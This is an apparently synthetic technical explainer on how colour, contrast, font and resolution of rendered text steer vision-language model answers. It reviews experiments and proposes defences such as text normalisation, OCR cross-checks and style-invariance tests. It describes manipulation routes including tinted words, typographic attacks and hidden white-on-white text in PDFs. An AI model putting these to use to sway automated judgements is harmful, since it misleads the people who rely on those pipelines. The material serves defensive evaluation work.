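# Safeguards for vision-language pipelines that read documents and screenshots: normalisation, OCR cross-checks and style-invariance testing

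## How these systems read text in images, and what styling is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to pull figures out of financial reports, find clauses in contracts, screen job applications and operate a phone or computer from screenshots. In much of this work the words arrive as *rendered text*, which is text stored as pixels rather than characters. Rendered text always has some *styling*, which is how the words look, including their colour, contrast with the background, font, size and weight.

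Human readers mostly ignore styling when they work out what a sentence means, but VLMs do so less reliably. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, recoloured the positive or negative words in images of short sentences and found that the sentiment label shifted with the colour in some of the models they tested. Their example is "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". In plain black, the sentence is evenly balanced, and "neutral" would be a reasonable label. If only the word "excellent" is changed to green, a model may answer "positive". *Styling-based steering* is a change of answer caused by styling alone, whether or not anybody intended it.

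### From the page to the answer

Suppose the sentence is in a PDF of customer feedback and a company wants a sentiment label for it. Software first renders the page as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. White paper is (255, 255, 255) and black ink is (0, 0, 0). Scans and screenshots are already pixel grids.

The system then resizes the image, which can make small text unreadable. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, and 10-point type on it is about 42 pixels tall. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to the model details in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). This shrinks the 10-point type to about 4 pixels tall, too small to read. Newer systems keep more detail. Google's *Document understanding*,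 the documentation for its Gemini models, gives a limit of 3,072 by 3,072 pixels per page, so the same scan loses only about an eighth of its height. InternVL3.5, another open model, can split a large image into several sub-images and encode each one separately. Alibaba's Qwen models accept images of varying size. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced that design because earlier models lost fine detail with a fixed input size, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes the same front end in models up to Qwen3-VL.

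The model then cuts the resized image into small squares called patches and passes them through three components. The *vision encoder* turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes information between the vectors, so that the vector for a fragment of the letter "x" also depends on its neighbours. A *connector* converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, often merging some of them. The *language model* produces the answer.

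In Qwen2-VL, the connector merges four neighbouring patches into one *visual token*, the unit that the language model receives. A 224 by 224 image with 14-pixel patches has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, which become 64 merged tokens. Two markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for the successor model, Qwen2.5-VL, as height × width / (14 × 14 × 4). Ide and colleagues drew their sentences on a canvas of 800 by 600 pixels, which comes to about 612 tokens. Qwen3-VL has 16-pixel patches, so the same canvas comes to about 469. Two models from one family therefore divide the word "excellent" in different places, which is one reason to be careful about applying one model's results to another.

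The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the visual tokens, the question and what it has written so far. A balanced sentence is therefore a sensitive test, because when "positive" and "neutral" are almost equally probable, a small shift in the visual tokens can change the label. Changing the label of a one-sided sentence, such as "The new system is excellent", should take a larger shift.

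### Why colour arrives together with the letters

Colour and letter shape are merged when the image is divided into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, the design behind most current vision encoders. This design divides an image of height H and width W with C colour channels into N = HW/P² patches, each P pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a single list of P² × C numbers. For 16-pixel patches in colour, that is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A matrix learned in training then converts the list into the patch's vector. A letter appears in the list only as a pattern of colour values, with no separate entries for its identity and its colour.

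Recolouring a word changes those values. In the strongest green that Ide and colleagues used, each pixel inside a letter stroke goes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 136, 0), so only one of its three numbers changes, and the letter shapes stay where they were. Lowering the contrast changes the same numbers. Their faintest grey has the value 240, which is only 15 steps from the white background, while black is 255 steps away, so a patch of very faint text is numerically close to a patch of blank paper.

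Training could in principle teach an encoder to discard colour, and developers do train models heavily on reading. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a set of 30 million images for text recognition alone. But the same model also has to answer questions about photographs and charts, where the user often wants to know about colour. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model to preserve both low-level and high-level visual information.

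There is good evidence that information about text colour reaches a VLM's answer. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 VLMs multiple-choice questions about the look of rendered text. Thirteen named the colour correctly 89 to 100% of the time. (The other two scored near the 25% chance level on every property, so their results tell us little about colour.) When asked whether the text was regular, bold, italic or bold italic, no model scored above 34%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to what a single patch contains. Its average colour is enough to name the text colour, but a bold stroke is thick only in comparison with the regular weight of the same typeface. Bold type might still steer an answer, because a model may be affected by a property it cannot name, and Zhou and colleagues tested only naming.

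A plain character string carries none of this styling. Vo (2026) explains in the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* that text enters a language model as tokens from a finite vocabulary. The entry for "excellent" is the same whether the page showed the word in black, green or pale grey. Visual tokens, by contrast, are vectors of continuous values, which can represent any shade.

### Other routes to the words

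Pipelines can also obtain the words as characters. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) converts text in pixels into characters. It works on any visible text, including text in scans and screenshots, but it makes errors, especially when the type is faint or tiny. *Stored text* is the characters held in a PDF or HTML file. Reading it introduces no recognition errors, but it may differ from what the page shows. For web pages, pipelines can also use the element tree, which a browser builds from the HTML. It is a nested structure of headings, paragraphs, links and buttons, each with its text. The tree also records properties such as an element's colour or whether a button is disabled, so a program can look these up instead of judging them from pixels.

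Commercial services mix the routes, and the user may not know which one produced an answer. According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using Claude models, the system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text next to it, so the model receives both the green "excellent" and a colourless copy of the word. When users upload PDFs to Claude, files of up to 100 pages go through as text and visuals, and those of 101 to 1,000 pages as text only, according to Anthropic's help page on uploads. A company that adds a long appendix to a 95-page report may therefore remove the influence of colour without noticing.

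Google likewise passes a PDF's stored text to its Gemini 3 models together with the page images. It treats HTML and Markdown files as plain text, which discards their formatting. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists a model for which OCR of scanned PDFs is off by default. A scan usually has no stored text, so with OCR off the model gets only the pixels.

### Recoloured words, added words and hidden words

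Styling-based steering is easy to confuse with two related problems. In the running example, somebody has recoloured "excellent", but the words are the same on the page, in the file and in any correct transcription. If somebody instead added the line "Overall rating: five stars" under the sentence, that would be a *typographic attack*, the addition of misleading words to an image. Ide and colleagues cite earlier work on such attacks and say their own method differs because it adds no words. The second problem is hidden text, such as the line "This customer was delighted" in white type on a white PDF page. Neither a person looking at the page nor a model given only the page image can see the line, but software that extracts the stored text returns it like any other.

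These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Redrawing all text in black removes the effect of the green word but leaves the five stars, since a faithful copy of the page includes them. If the redrawing starts from the stored text, it will also print the delighted-customer text in plain black, where the model can read it.

Type that is one shade off white is a borderline case, because most people can't see it but it is still present in the pixels. Ide and colleagues point to earlier findings that barely visible text can affect a VLM.

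Styling-based steering may be accidental or deliberate. A reporting template that prints good news in green can cause it by accident, as can a photocopier low on toner. A job applicant who has read about colour effects might deliberately tint the strengths on a CV. The pixels may be identical in both cases, so inspecting the image cannot settle which it was. However, the difference affects how risk should be estimated. Accidental styling takes the forms found in ordinary documents, so an average over typical documents describes its risk fairly well. A deliberate manipulator tries many colours and keeps the one that works, so the worst case is the relevant figure.

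### Decorative styling and styling that carries meaning

Ide and colleagues treat colour as decoration in their test, assuming that people regard a coloured word as ordinary formatting and not as an instruction. The assumption is reasonable for their sentences, but they did not check it with human readers, and a reader could take a green "excellent" as the writer's emphasis.

Elsewhere styling is part of the content. A line through a contract clause means the clause no longer applies. Many accounts show losses in red, sometimes without a minus sign. A greyed-out button is one the user cannot press. Zhou and colleagues give two milder examples. Document-analysis software has to tell headings from body text by their size, and screen readers for blind users need to identify which words are emphasised.

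A model that ignored styling would therefore get all of these wrong. It would treat the deleted clause as being in force and report the loss as a profit. Plain text extraction has the same defect, because the extracted string doesn't show which words were struck out. The model's answer should change when meaningful styling changes, but not when decorative styling does. Somebody has to decide which styling is meaningful for each type of document, and that decision depends on the documents rather than the model.

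### Where the three safeguards come from

Ide and colleagues proposed the three safeguards in one sentence of the discussion section of their August 2026 paper: normalising rendered text before the model processes it, cross-checking answers from the image against text from OCR, and adding style-invariance checks to evaluation suites. They did not test any of the three. Their experiments measure the steering effect in four open models. In a small reading test, each VLM also had to read single words at different levels of contrast, but this was meant to find when text becomes unreadable and did not compare answers from the image with answers from extracted text.

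The proposals act at different points in the pipeline. *Normalisation* converts all text to one fixed appearance, say black type on white in a single font, before the vision encoder receives the page. A green "Excellent" and a red loss would both become black. A *cross-check* leaves the image unchanged and compares two outputs, one answer from the image and one from the extracted text. If the image gives "positive" and the text gives "neutral", the pipeline can hold the document for a person to review. A *style-invariance test* is part of evaluation, usually before deployment. Testers make copies of an image that differ only in styling and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

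Style-invariance testing relies on what software engineers call a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how outputs must relate when an input changes in a known way. Testers can apply such a rule without knowing the correct answer. Reasonable people may disagree over whether the running example is neutral or slightly negative, but the label for the green version should equal the label for the black one. The rule can also require outputs to differ. For instance, the answer to "Does this clause apply?" must change once somebody strikes the clause out.

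A *flip* is a different answer to the same question after a change of styling. A raw count of flips overstates the effect of styling, because some systems give varying answers even to identical input. The rate at which answers differ between identical runs is the *noise floor*. If 3% of answers differ between two runs on the same black text and 5% differ between black and green text, the colour accounts for roughly two of the five percentage points.

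A related measure covers changes of format as well. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and defined the *render-equivalence rate* (RER) as the share of questions that a model answers identically in every form:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{\text{questions with } f(\text{text}) = f(\text{image}) = f(\text{mixed})}{N}$$

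Here f is the model's answer and N is the number of questions. An RER of 1 means perfect consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong, so the rate should be reported alongside the model's accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues also had each model transcribe the image first, and calculated the rate separately for the questions it had transcribed correctly. Differences remained in that subset, so reading the words correctly does not guarantee the same answer.

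## How much styling changes a model's answers

In experiments, the effect of styling ranges from nothing measurable to differences in nearly half of the labels. It depends on the model, on whether the task calls for a judgement or has one right answer, and on whether the text is still readable.

### Recoloured words and sentiment labels

Ide and colleagues generated 100 short sentences by inserting positive and negative words from a fixed list into neutral templates. They drew each sentence once entirely in black and 36 times with either the positive or the negative words in colour. The colours were red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta, each at three intensities. The weakest green, (0, 34, 0), is very close to black.

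Four open models from 2024 labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative. Ide and colleagues scored the labels +1, 0 and −1. The bias of a colour condition c is the average score in that colour minus the average score in black:

$$B_c = S_c - S_{\text{black}}, \qquad S_c = \frac{n^{+}_c - n^{-}_c}{N}$$

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative labels in a condition, and N is the number of sentences. Suppose a model labels all 100 sentences neutral when they are in black, and colouring the positive words green changes 30 of those labels to positive. The bias is then +0.30. If the green changed 30 labels to positive and another 30 to negative, the bias would be zero even though 60 labels had flipped. The measure therefore captures the net shift and can miss flips that cancel out.

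A second set of 100 longer sentences had the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other. The table gives the most positive and most negative bias over the 36 colour conditions, and the range between them.

| Model | Most positive bias, short sentences | Most negative bias, short sentences | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
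| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A single label can move by at most two steps, from negative to positive, so Qwen2-VL's range of 0.90 means that at least 45 of the 100 short sentences had different labels in its most positive and most negative conditions. Colouring the positive words green or blue produced the most positive results, and colouring the negative words red produced the most negative.

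However, each range is the gap between the highest and lowest of 36 values, and some gap would be expected even if colour had no consistent direction. If k labels out of 100 move one step up or down at random in each condition, the standard deviation of the bias is √k/100, and the range over 36 conditions is typically about 4.2 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, k = 8 gives a range of 0.12, which is LLaVA-Vicuna's figure, so the two LLaVA results are no evidence that colour shifts those models' answers in a consistent direction. Even if every label moves (k = 100), the range is typically about 0.42. The short-sentence ranges of IDEFICS2 and Qwen2-VL are larger than that, and in both models the bias tended to grow with the intensity of the colour, so chance is a poor explanation for those ranges.

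The extremes of +0.42 and −0.48 apply to deliberate steering of Qwen2-VL. A report template that happens to contain some coloured words should cause a smaller shift.

It is less clear whether the hue itself matters. A coloured word stands out among black ones, and a model might give more weight to words that stand out. Blue positive words pushed Qwen2-VL's answers upwards much as green ones did, even though blue has no obvious link with praise.

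 Emphasis and hue may both contribute, and the design does not separate them.

In the long sentences, most of the models followed position instead. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Mistral always gave the label that matched the second half of the sentence, whatever the colours. They had no close decisions that colour could change, which explains the ranges of zero. This stability is not a strength, because the models ignored half of the sentence.

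Ide and colleagues conclude that colour becomes secondary in such structured text. IDEFICS2 does not fit that conclusion, because its range across colours rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Ide and colleagues report that its label matched the first half in 93% of cases, but that figure cannot hold for every colour. If only seven labels broke the pattern in each colour, any two colours could differ in at most 14 sentences, and the range could not exceed 0.28. IDEFICS2 must therefore have broken the pattern far more often in some colours.

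### Hue inside an image encoder

To look for a cause, Ide and colleagues examined CLIP, a model that converts both images and text into vectors in one shared space. The vector for a picture of a dog lies near the vector for the word "dog". They drew six single words, among them "good", "bad", "safe" and "dangerous", and varied the hue while the letters stayed the same. For each image they measured how far its vector lay along a line from one text vector to its opposite. Up to scaling, the position on the line from "bad" to "good" is

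$$s(x) = v(x) \cdot (t_{\text{good}} - t_{\text{bad}})$$

where v(x) is the vector of the image and t is the vector of a word given as text. If CLIP represented only the word, s would stay constant as the hue changed. Instead, several words moved together, towards "good" near green and towards "bad" near blue. The line from "sad" to "happy" showed a similar dependence on hue, and the lines for safety and temperature showed a weaker one.

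So hue affects the part of the vector that represents meaning, at least in CLIP. But the probe's results match those of the label experiment poorly. The probe places blue at the unfavourable end, whereas positive words in blue gave Qwen2-VL one of its largest positive shifts. Ide and colleagues present the probe as a diagnostic and do not claim that it shows the mechanism in all four models.

### Faint text and a conspicuous wrong word

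The contrast experiment used 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia passages. Each image showed a question and up to 600 characters of the passage around the answer. One word or phrase was pure black, and the rest was in one of six grey levels from 1 (almost black) to 240 (almost white). The black part was either the correct answer or a *decoy*, the word in the passage closest in meaning to the answer according to CLIP.

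Ide and colleagues measured two things. The *induced error rate* is the share of answers that contain the decoy:

$$\text{IER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[d_i \subset \hat{a}_i]$$

where d is the decoy and â is the model's answer. The F1 score measures overlap with the correct answer. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave) as 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect answer scores 1.

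| Model | F1, nothing highlighted | F1, answer highlighted | Decoy in answer, other text almost black | Decoy in answer, other text almost white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.745 | 0.828 | 4% | 6% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.054 | 0.064 | 24% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.056 | 0.061 | 19% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.053 | 0.058 | 27% | 27% |

The F1 scores make it hard to interpret the rise from 24% to 36% in IDEFICS2 as a strong effect of contrast. Three of the four models score about 0.05, which Ide and colleagues take as a sign that these models could hardly read the passage in this set-up. Wordy answers may also lower the scores, since every extra word reduces precision. A 50-word answer that includes the correct two-word phrase scores only about 0.08. A long answer is also more likely to contain the decoy by accident.

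The first column of decoy rates supports the same conclusion. At grey level 1, the surrounding text has the value (1, 1, 1) and the decoy (0, 0, 0), a difference too small to see. IDEFICS2 still included the decoy in 24% of its answers. Styling did not cause those errors, so the change in contrast accounts for the remaining 12 answers in 100. The corresponding figure is six for LLaVA-Vicuna and zero for LLaVA-Mistral.

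Qwen2-VL is the only one of the four models that clearly read the passages, and the decoy hardly affected it. Its induced error rate rose by two answers in 100, and its F1 was 0.738 with the decoy highlighted, against 0.745 with nothing highlighted. Highlighting the correct answer had a much larger effect, raising F1 to 0.828. Qwen2-VL also had the widest colour range on short sentences, so colour can still affect a model's judgements even if it can read a passage.

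In the single-word reading test, accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. A minimum contrast that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another.

### Decorative lettering and descriptions

Wang, Larson and Zhao (2026), in *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions*, studied open-ended answers rather than sentiment labels, which allow only three answers. They drew the names of cat and dog breeds on blank backgrounds and asked models to list adjectives describing each breed. The plain images had black letters in eight sans-serif fonts such as Arial and Verdana. The decorative images had eight script or cursive fonts such as Brush and Edwardian, in black, red, blue, green or purple. Font sizes and positions were the same in both groups.

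The models were GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025). Both identified the breed in at least 96% of the images in each style. Wang and colleagues discarded any image that either model misread and kept 32 breeds, with 36 images per breed in each style. They then asked each model the question in five wordings, repeating each wording five times per image, which produced 900 lists for each breed, style and model.

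To compare the lists, they calculated how often each adjective occurred in each style and took the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w} |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

P(w) is the share of adjective w in the plain style and Q(w) its share in the decorative style. In an invented example, "small" and "playful" each make up half of the mentions in the plain style, while the decorative style gives 30% "small", 50% "playful" and 20% "loyal". The distance is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the mentions have moved from one adjective to another. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no adjective in common.

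The distances were clearly above zero for every breed, and generally larger for the Qwen model than for GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues also report p < 0.001 in every case, but that test assumes independent observations. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so five repeats of one question are probably near-copies, and the effective sample is smaller than the test assumes.

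A different comparison in the same experiment is more convincing. Any two fonts will produce slightly different lists, so Wang and colleagues calculated the distance between the lists from individual fonts. In both models, lists from fonts of different styles were further apart on average than lists from fonts of the same style, so the difference between styles exceeds the variation expected from a change of font alone.

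For 13 of the 32 breeds, the Qwen model's three most frequent adjectives differed between plain and decorative lettering. In five of these, a physical trait replaced one of temperament, or the reverse. With decorative lettering, the Maine Coon changed from "strong" to "gentle", the Pomeranian from "small" to "loyal", the Pug from "small" to "playful" and the Ragdoll from "fluffy" to "affectionate". The Miniature Pinscher changed from a temperament trait to a physical one. Five breeds are too few to establish that decorative lettering leads the model to use emotional language, and Wang and colleagues say that this needs more work.

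These adjectives may all be accurate, since a Pug is both small and playful, but styling changed which accurate details the model mentioned. This poses little risk to a pipeline that copies an invoice number from a page, but more to one that writes a short description of a job applicant. The decorative style changed both the fonts and the colours, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. Colour is a plausible cause, because models were much better at naming colours than type styles in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

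### Coloured, small and blurred exam questions

In REST+, an extension of their consistency benchmark, Van Sprang and colleagues used questions with one correct answer to test whether styling makes models answer incorrectly. They took 1,085 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and rendered each as ten images. Nine had black text, in every combination of three fonts and three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch). The tenth had coloured text at the highest resolution. They asked 15 models to reason step by step before answering.

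The render-equivalence rate was lower in this benchmark than in the first, which compared only three forms of each question. Among questions that the models had transcribed correctly, the rate fell from 90.7% to 67.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 90.3% to 65.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. InternVL3-14B, an open model, had the highest rate at 72.1%. All three models date from 2025.

Much of this fall comes from counting more versions. If each of ten images had an independent 97% chance of producing the same answer as the text, all ten would do so for only about 74% of questions (0.97¹⁰). Some of GPT-5-mini's answers may also have varied between runs regardless of styling, because Van Sprang and colleagues could not set its temperature.

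Resolution had a clear effect, mostly because models misread small or blurred letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4% at 50, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 73.4%. Among the images it had transcribed correctly, accuracy fell much less, from 83.6% to 82.1%. GPT-5-mini lost 3.5 points even on correctly transcribed images, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly better at the lowest resolution than at the highest.

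In other experiments too, shrinking did little harm until the letters became hard to read. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that most models kept their accuracy on school science questions when the image shrank to half its size, but lost it quickly below that. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy held steady at every size tested. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied the font size instead, using Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, both from 2025. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and highest at 32 to 48 points. At 64 points it levelled off or dipped because the lines wrapped more often.

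Van Sprang and colleagues report that most models in REST+ did better with coloured text than with black, especially when the text was red or yellow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8% with red text and 81.9% with black. If colour really helped, turning all text black would lower accuracy.

The evidence for this is weak, however, because each question appeared in only one of the six colours. The red score therefore seems to be based on about 180 questions, and the black score on all 1,085. For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, the score on 180 questions can easily be five points too high or too low by chance. Every model beat its black score in at least one colour, but chance would produce that too, because if each of the six colours is equally likely to score above or below black, the probability that all six score below it is 1 in 64.

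Counting only correctly transcribed questions, 13 of the 15 models scored higher in red than in black, and 10 scored lower in blue. This agreement does not show that colour caused the differences, because all the models answered the same questions in the same colours. The pattern could also arise if the red questions happened to be easier and the blue ones harder. Rendering every question in all six colours would remove this problem.

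REST+ also tests something different from the sentiment experiment. Van Sprang and colleagues coloured the whole question, so no single word stood out. Even a finding of no effect would not settle whether one green word can change a model's judgement.

### The disagreement over fonts

In REST+, switching between DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font made almost no difference, with most models staying within two percentage points. Sun and colleagues compared a standard font, the same font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font called Priestacy. They report swings of up to 47 points and state that their result directly contradicts REST+.

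Sun and colleagues suggest that they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. This cannot be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues also report accuracy for each font. Four other differences between the experiments matter more.

The fonts are the most obvious of these. In Sun and colleagues' results, the inverted and monospaced styles did little harm, and the large losses came from the handwriting. Van Sprang and colleagues had checked by eye that all their fonts were legible even at the lowest resolution. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary and handwriting-like fonts on the same models. Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results, while Brush Script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%, a real loss but much smaller than 47 points.

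The treatment of misread text also differs. The main REST+ figures exclude any image that the model transcribed wrongly, which removes most of the harm from a hard-to-read font. With those images included, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7% in DejaVu Sans and 76.3% in Courier New, and its render-equivalence rate dropped from 74.7% to 54.9%. So REST+ does show a font effect, which matters to users whose pipelines misread Courier New, even if the model reasons well about the pages it reads correctly.

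The instructions to the models also differed. Van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues mainly asked for a final answer between two tags. Given an image, models often replied with hardly any working. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 32 characters per reply, compared with 618 when it received the same questions as text. A model that writes out its reasoning may be more likely to detect that a misread word makes no sense.

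The 47-point swing is the largest among many combinations of model and task, and some of those scores are unstable for reasons unrelated to fonts. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the image contained both the problem and the instruction, but 4.5% when the instruction came separately as text. The model must still have been able to read the problem, so the drop probably reflects how it responded to the instruction or formatted its answer. Similar failures could account for part of a swing between two fonts.

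Together, the results suggest that switching between common printed fonts rarely matters as long as the model reads the text correctly. Handwriting-like fonts lower accuracy, but how much varies widely with the model and the task.

### Which models the numbers describe

The strongest evidence that colour can steer answers comes from Qwen2-VL-7B and IDEFICS2-8B, two small models from 2024. The tests of fonts and resolution include newer models, the most recent being the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, which Sun and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but only to compare questions given as text with questions given as images. It lost 1.6 points when the questions were images, and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. None of the five studies includes a model from the second half of 2026.

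Newer models may still have this problem, though not necessarily to the same degree. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Mistral-7B are similar in size and appeared in the same year, yet their colour ranges on the same short sentences were 0.90 and 0.04 respectively. The test images were also simpler than most documents. Nearly all the styling experiments used English text on a plain background, with no logos, tables or coloured headings. Anyone who needs a figure for a current model on real pages will have to measure it.

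## Normalising the text before the model sees it

Normalisation aims to turn differently styled copies of a page into the same image. Let x be a page with a green "excellent", x′ the same page in black, and N the normalising step. If N works perfectly, then

$$N(x) = N(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(N(x)) = f(N(x'))$$

where f is the model's answer. The model receives identical pixels in both cases, so colour cannot affect the answer and only the noise floor remains. This makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct.

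Software can normalise a page by changing the styling in the source file before the page becomes an image, converting the pixels afterwards, or extracting the words and printing them on a new page.

### Restyling the source file

HTML separates text from styling. The file contains the word "excellent", and a style rule such as "color: #008800" makes it the strongest green that Ide and colleagues used. A normaliser loads the page in a browser, adds rules that make all text black and all backgrounds white, and takes a screenshot. If these rules change only colours, the letters don't move, and the screenshot exactly matches the black version of the page, including the smoothed pixels at the edges of the letters.

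The added rules have to override the page's own. In CSS, the language of web styling, a page's author can mark a rule as important so that it overrides ordinary rules, and could use this to keep a word green. Browsers give even higher priority to important rules in a *user stylesheet*, which belongs to the person viewing the page, so the normaliser's rules should go in that stylesheet and be marked as important.

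Restyling the source is the most selective method, because the software still has access to each element's type. It can turn text black while keeping strike-through lines and leaving disabled buttons grey. Most losses come from overly broad rules. Making every background white removes the shading that separates table rows. Using a single font breaks icon fonts, which store symbols such as a shopping basket as characters, and wider letters may overflow their boxes and disappear. Restyling does not change text inside images.

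The software must remove invisible text, such as white words on a white background, before restyling, which would otherwise make that text readable.

PDF files are harder to restyle. A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions, such as to set the colour to green, select a font and draw characters at a given position. A program can rewrite the colour instructions and render the page again. Changing the font is riskier because the characters are positioned for the original letter widths, so a wider font makes them overlap.

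The instructions also contain little information about what the marks mean. A strike-through is often just a thin line across some words. White text in a dark table header comes from two instructions, one for the rectangle and one for the letters, so a program that blackens only the letters makes the header unreadable. Scanned pages are images, so they have no text colours to rewrite.

### Greyscale and contrast correction

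Pixel methods work on any image, including scans and screenshots. The simplest is conversion to greyscale, which replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one. The usual formula, called luma, is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The weights are unequal because people see green as brighter than red, and red as brighter than blue. In Ide and colleagues' strongest colours, the active channel has the value 136. Red text becomes grey 41, green text grey 80 and blue text grey 16, while black text stays at 0. The green "excellent" becomes dark grey but still differs from the black words around it, so greyscale alone does not normalise the page.

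A less common conversion, which keeps the smallest of the three channel values instead of a weighted average, works better on these colours. Each of the six hues in the experiment has at least one channel at zero, so all the coloured words become identical to black ones. But the same rule turns bright yellow highlighter, (255, 255, 0), into solid black and hides the text under it.

Contrast correction stretches the range of greys to fill the scale:

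$$y = 255 \cdot \frac{x - a}{b - a}$$

Here a is the darkest value on the page and b the lightest. If a faint photocopy has only grey text of value 192 on white, a is 192 and the text becomes fully black. But if the page also contains one black word, a is 0 and b is 255, so nothing changes. The same happens in the contrast experiment, where a black decoy appears among pale text. Some programs set a so that a small share of the page's pixels is darker than it, which helps if the black word covers less of the page than that share.

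### One threshold for the whole page

Thresholding turns every pixel darker than the threshold black and every other pixel white. With a threshold of 128, the strong red, green and blue words all turn black, as do the strong yellow, cyan and magenta ones, whose grey values are about 121, 95 and 56.

The text colour still has a small effect at the edges of the letters, where Ide and colleagues' images have smoothed pixels that mix text colour and background. If a black letter covers 60% of a pixel, the pixel has a grey value of 102 and turns black, but with a green letter the value is 150 and the pixel turns white. The green word therefore comes out slightly thinner than its neighbours. The difference is probably too small to matter, but the two images are not identical, so the guarantee at the start of this section no longer holds.

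Pale text is a more serious problem. In the contrast experiment, the threshold of 128 erases any context in grey 192 or 240 and leaves only the black decoy on a white page, so even Qwen2-VL, which mostly ignored the decoy, would have nothing else to read.

*Otsu's method* chooses the threshold from the page itself. It tries every possible threshold t and keeps the one that maximises

$$\sigma_B^2(t) = \omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,[\mu_0(t) - \mu_1(t)]^2$$

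where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels on the dark and light sides of t, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average greys on each side. The formula favours a split into two groups that are both large and far apart.

Suppose text covers 5% of a white page and one word in a hundred is black, roughly as in the decoy images. If the other words are in grey 192, a threshold between black and grey scores about 32, and one between grey and white scores about 200. Otsu's method picks the higher-scoring second threshold, and all the text becomes black. If the other words are in grey 240, the scores are about 32 and 14, so the method groups the pale text with the paper and erases it. Otsu's method therefore keeps some text that a fixed threshold of 128 would lose, but it still erases the faintest text. How faint text must be to disappear depends on how much black text the page contains.

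### A threshold for each neighbourhood

A single threshold also fails on a photographed page with a shadow across one corner, because shaded paper may be darker than pale ink elsewhere. Local methods calculate a separate threshold for every pixel from a small window around it. scikit-image's *Niblack and Sauvola Thresholding*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, recommends them for uneven backgrounds and especially for text recognition. Sauvola's formula is

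$$T(x,y) = m(x,y)\left[1 + k\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{R} - 1\right)\right]$$

where m is the average grey in the window, s is the standard deviation of the greys, R is the largest standard deviation expected and k controls how strict the method is. The defaults in scikit-image's *threshold_sauvola* are a window of 15 by 15 pixels and k = 0.2. GREYC's *PANDORE Version 6*, the manual of a French image-processing library, gives R = 128 and k = 0.5 as examples.

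Niblack's older, simpler formula is T = m − k·s, usually with k = 0.2. To compare the two, suppose the letters cover a fifth of the window and the paper is white. For text in grey 192, m is 242.4 and s is 25.2. Sauvola's threshold with k = 0.2 is about 204, so the text turns black. For text in grey 240, the threshold is still about 204, so the text turns white. The table gives the result for each colour.

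| Text colour | Grey value | Fixed threshold of 128 | Sauvola, k = 0.5 | Sauvola, k = 0.2 | Niblack, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | black | black | black | black |
| Strong blue | 16 | black | black | black | black |
| Strong red | 41 | black | black | black | black |
| Strong green | 80 | black | black | black | black |
| Pale grey | 192 | erased | erased | black | black |
| Almost white | 240 | erased | erased | erased | black |

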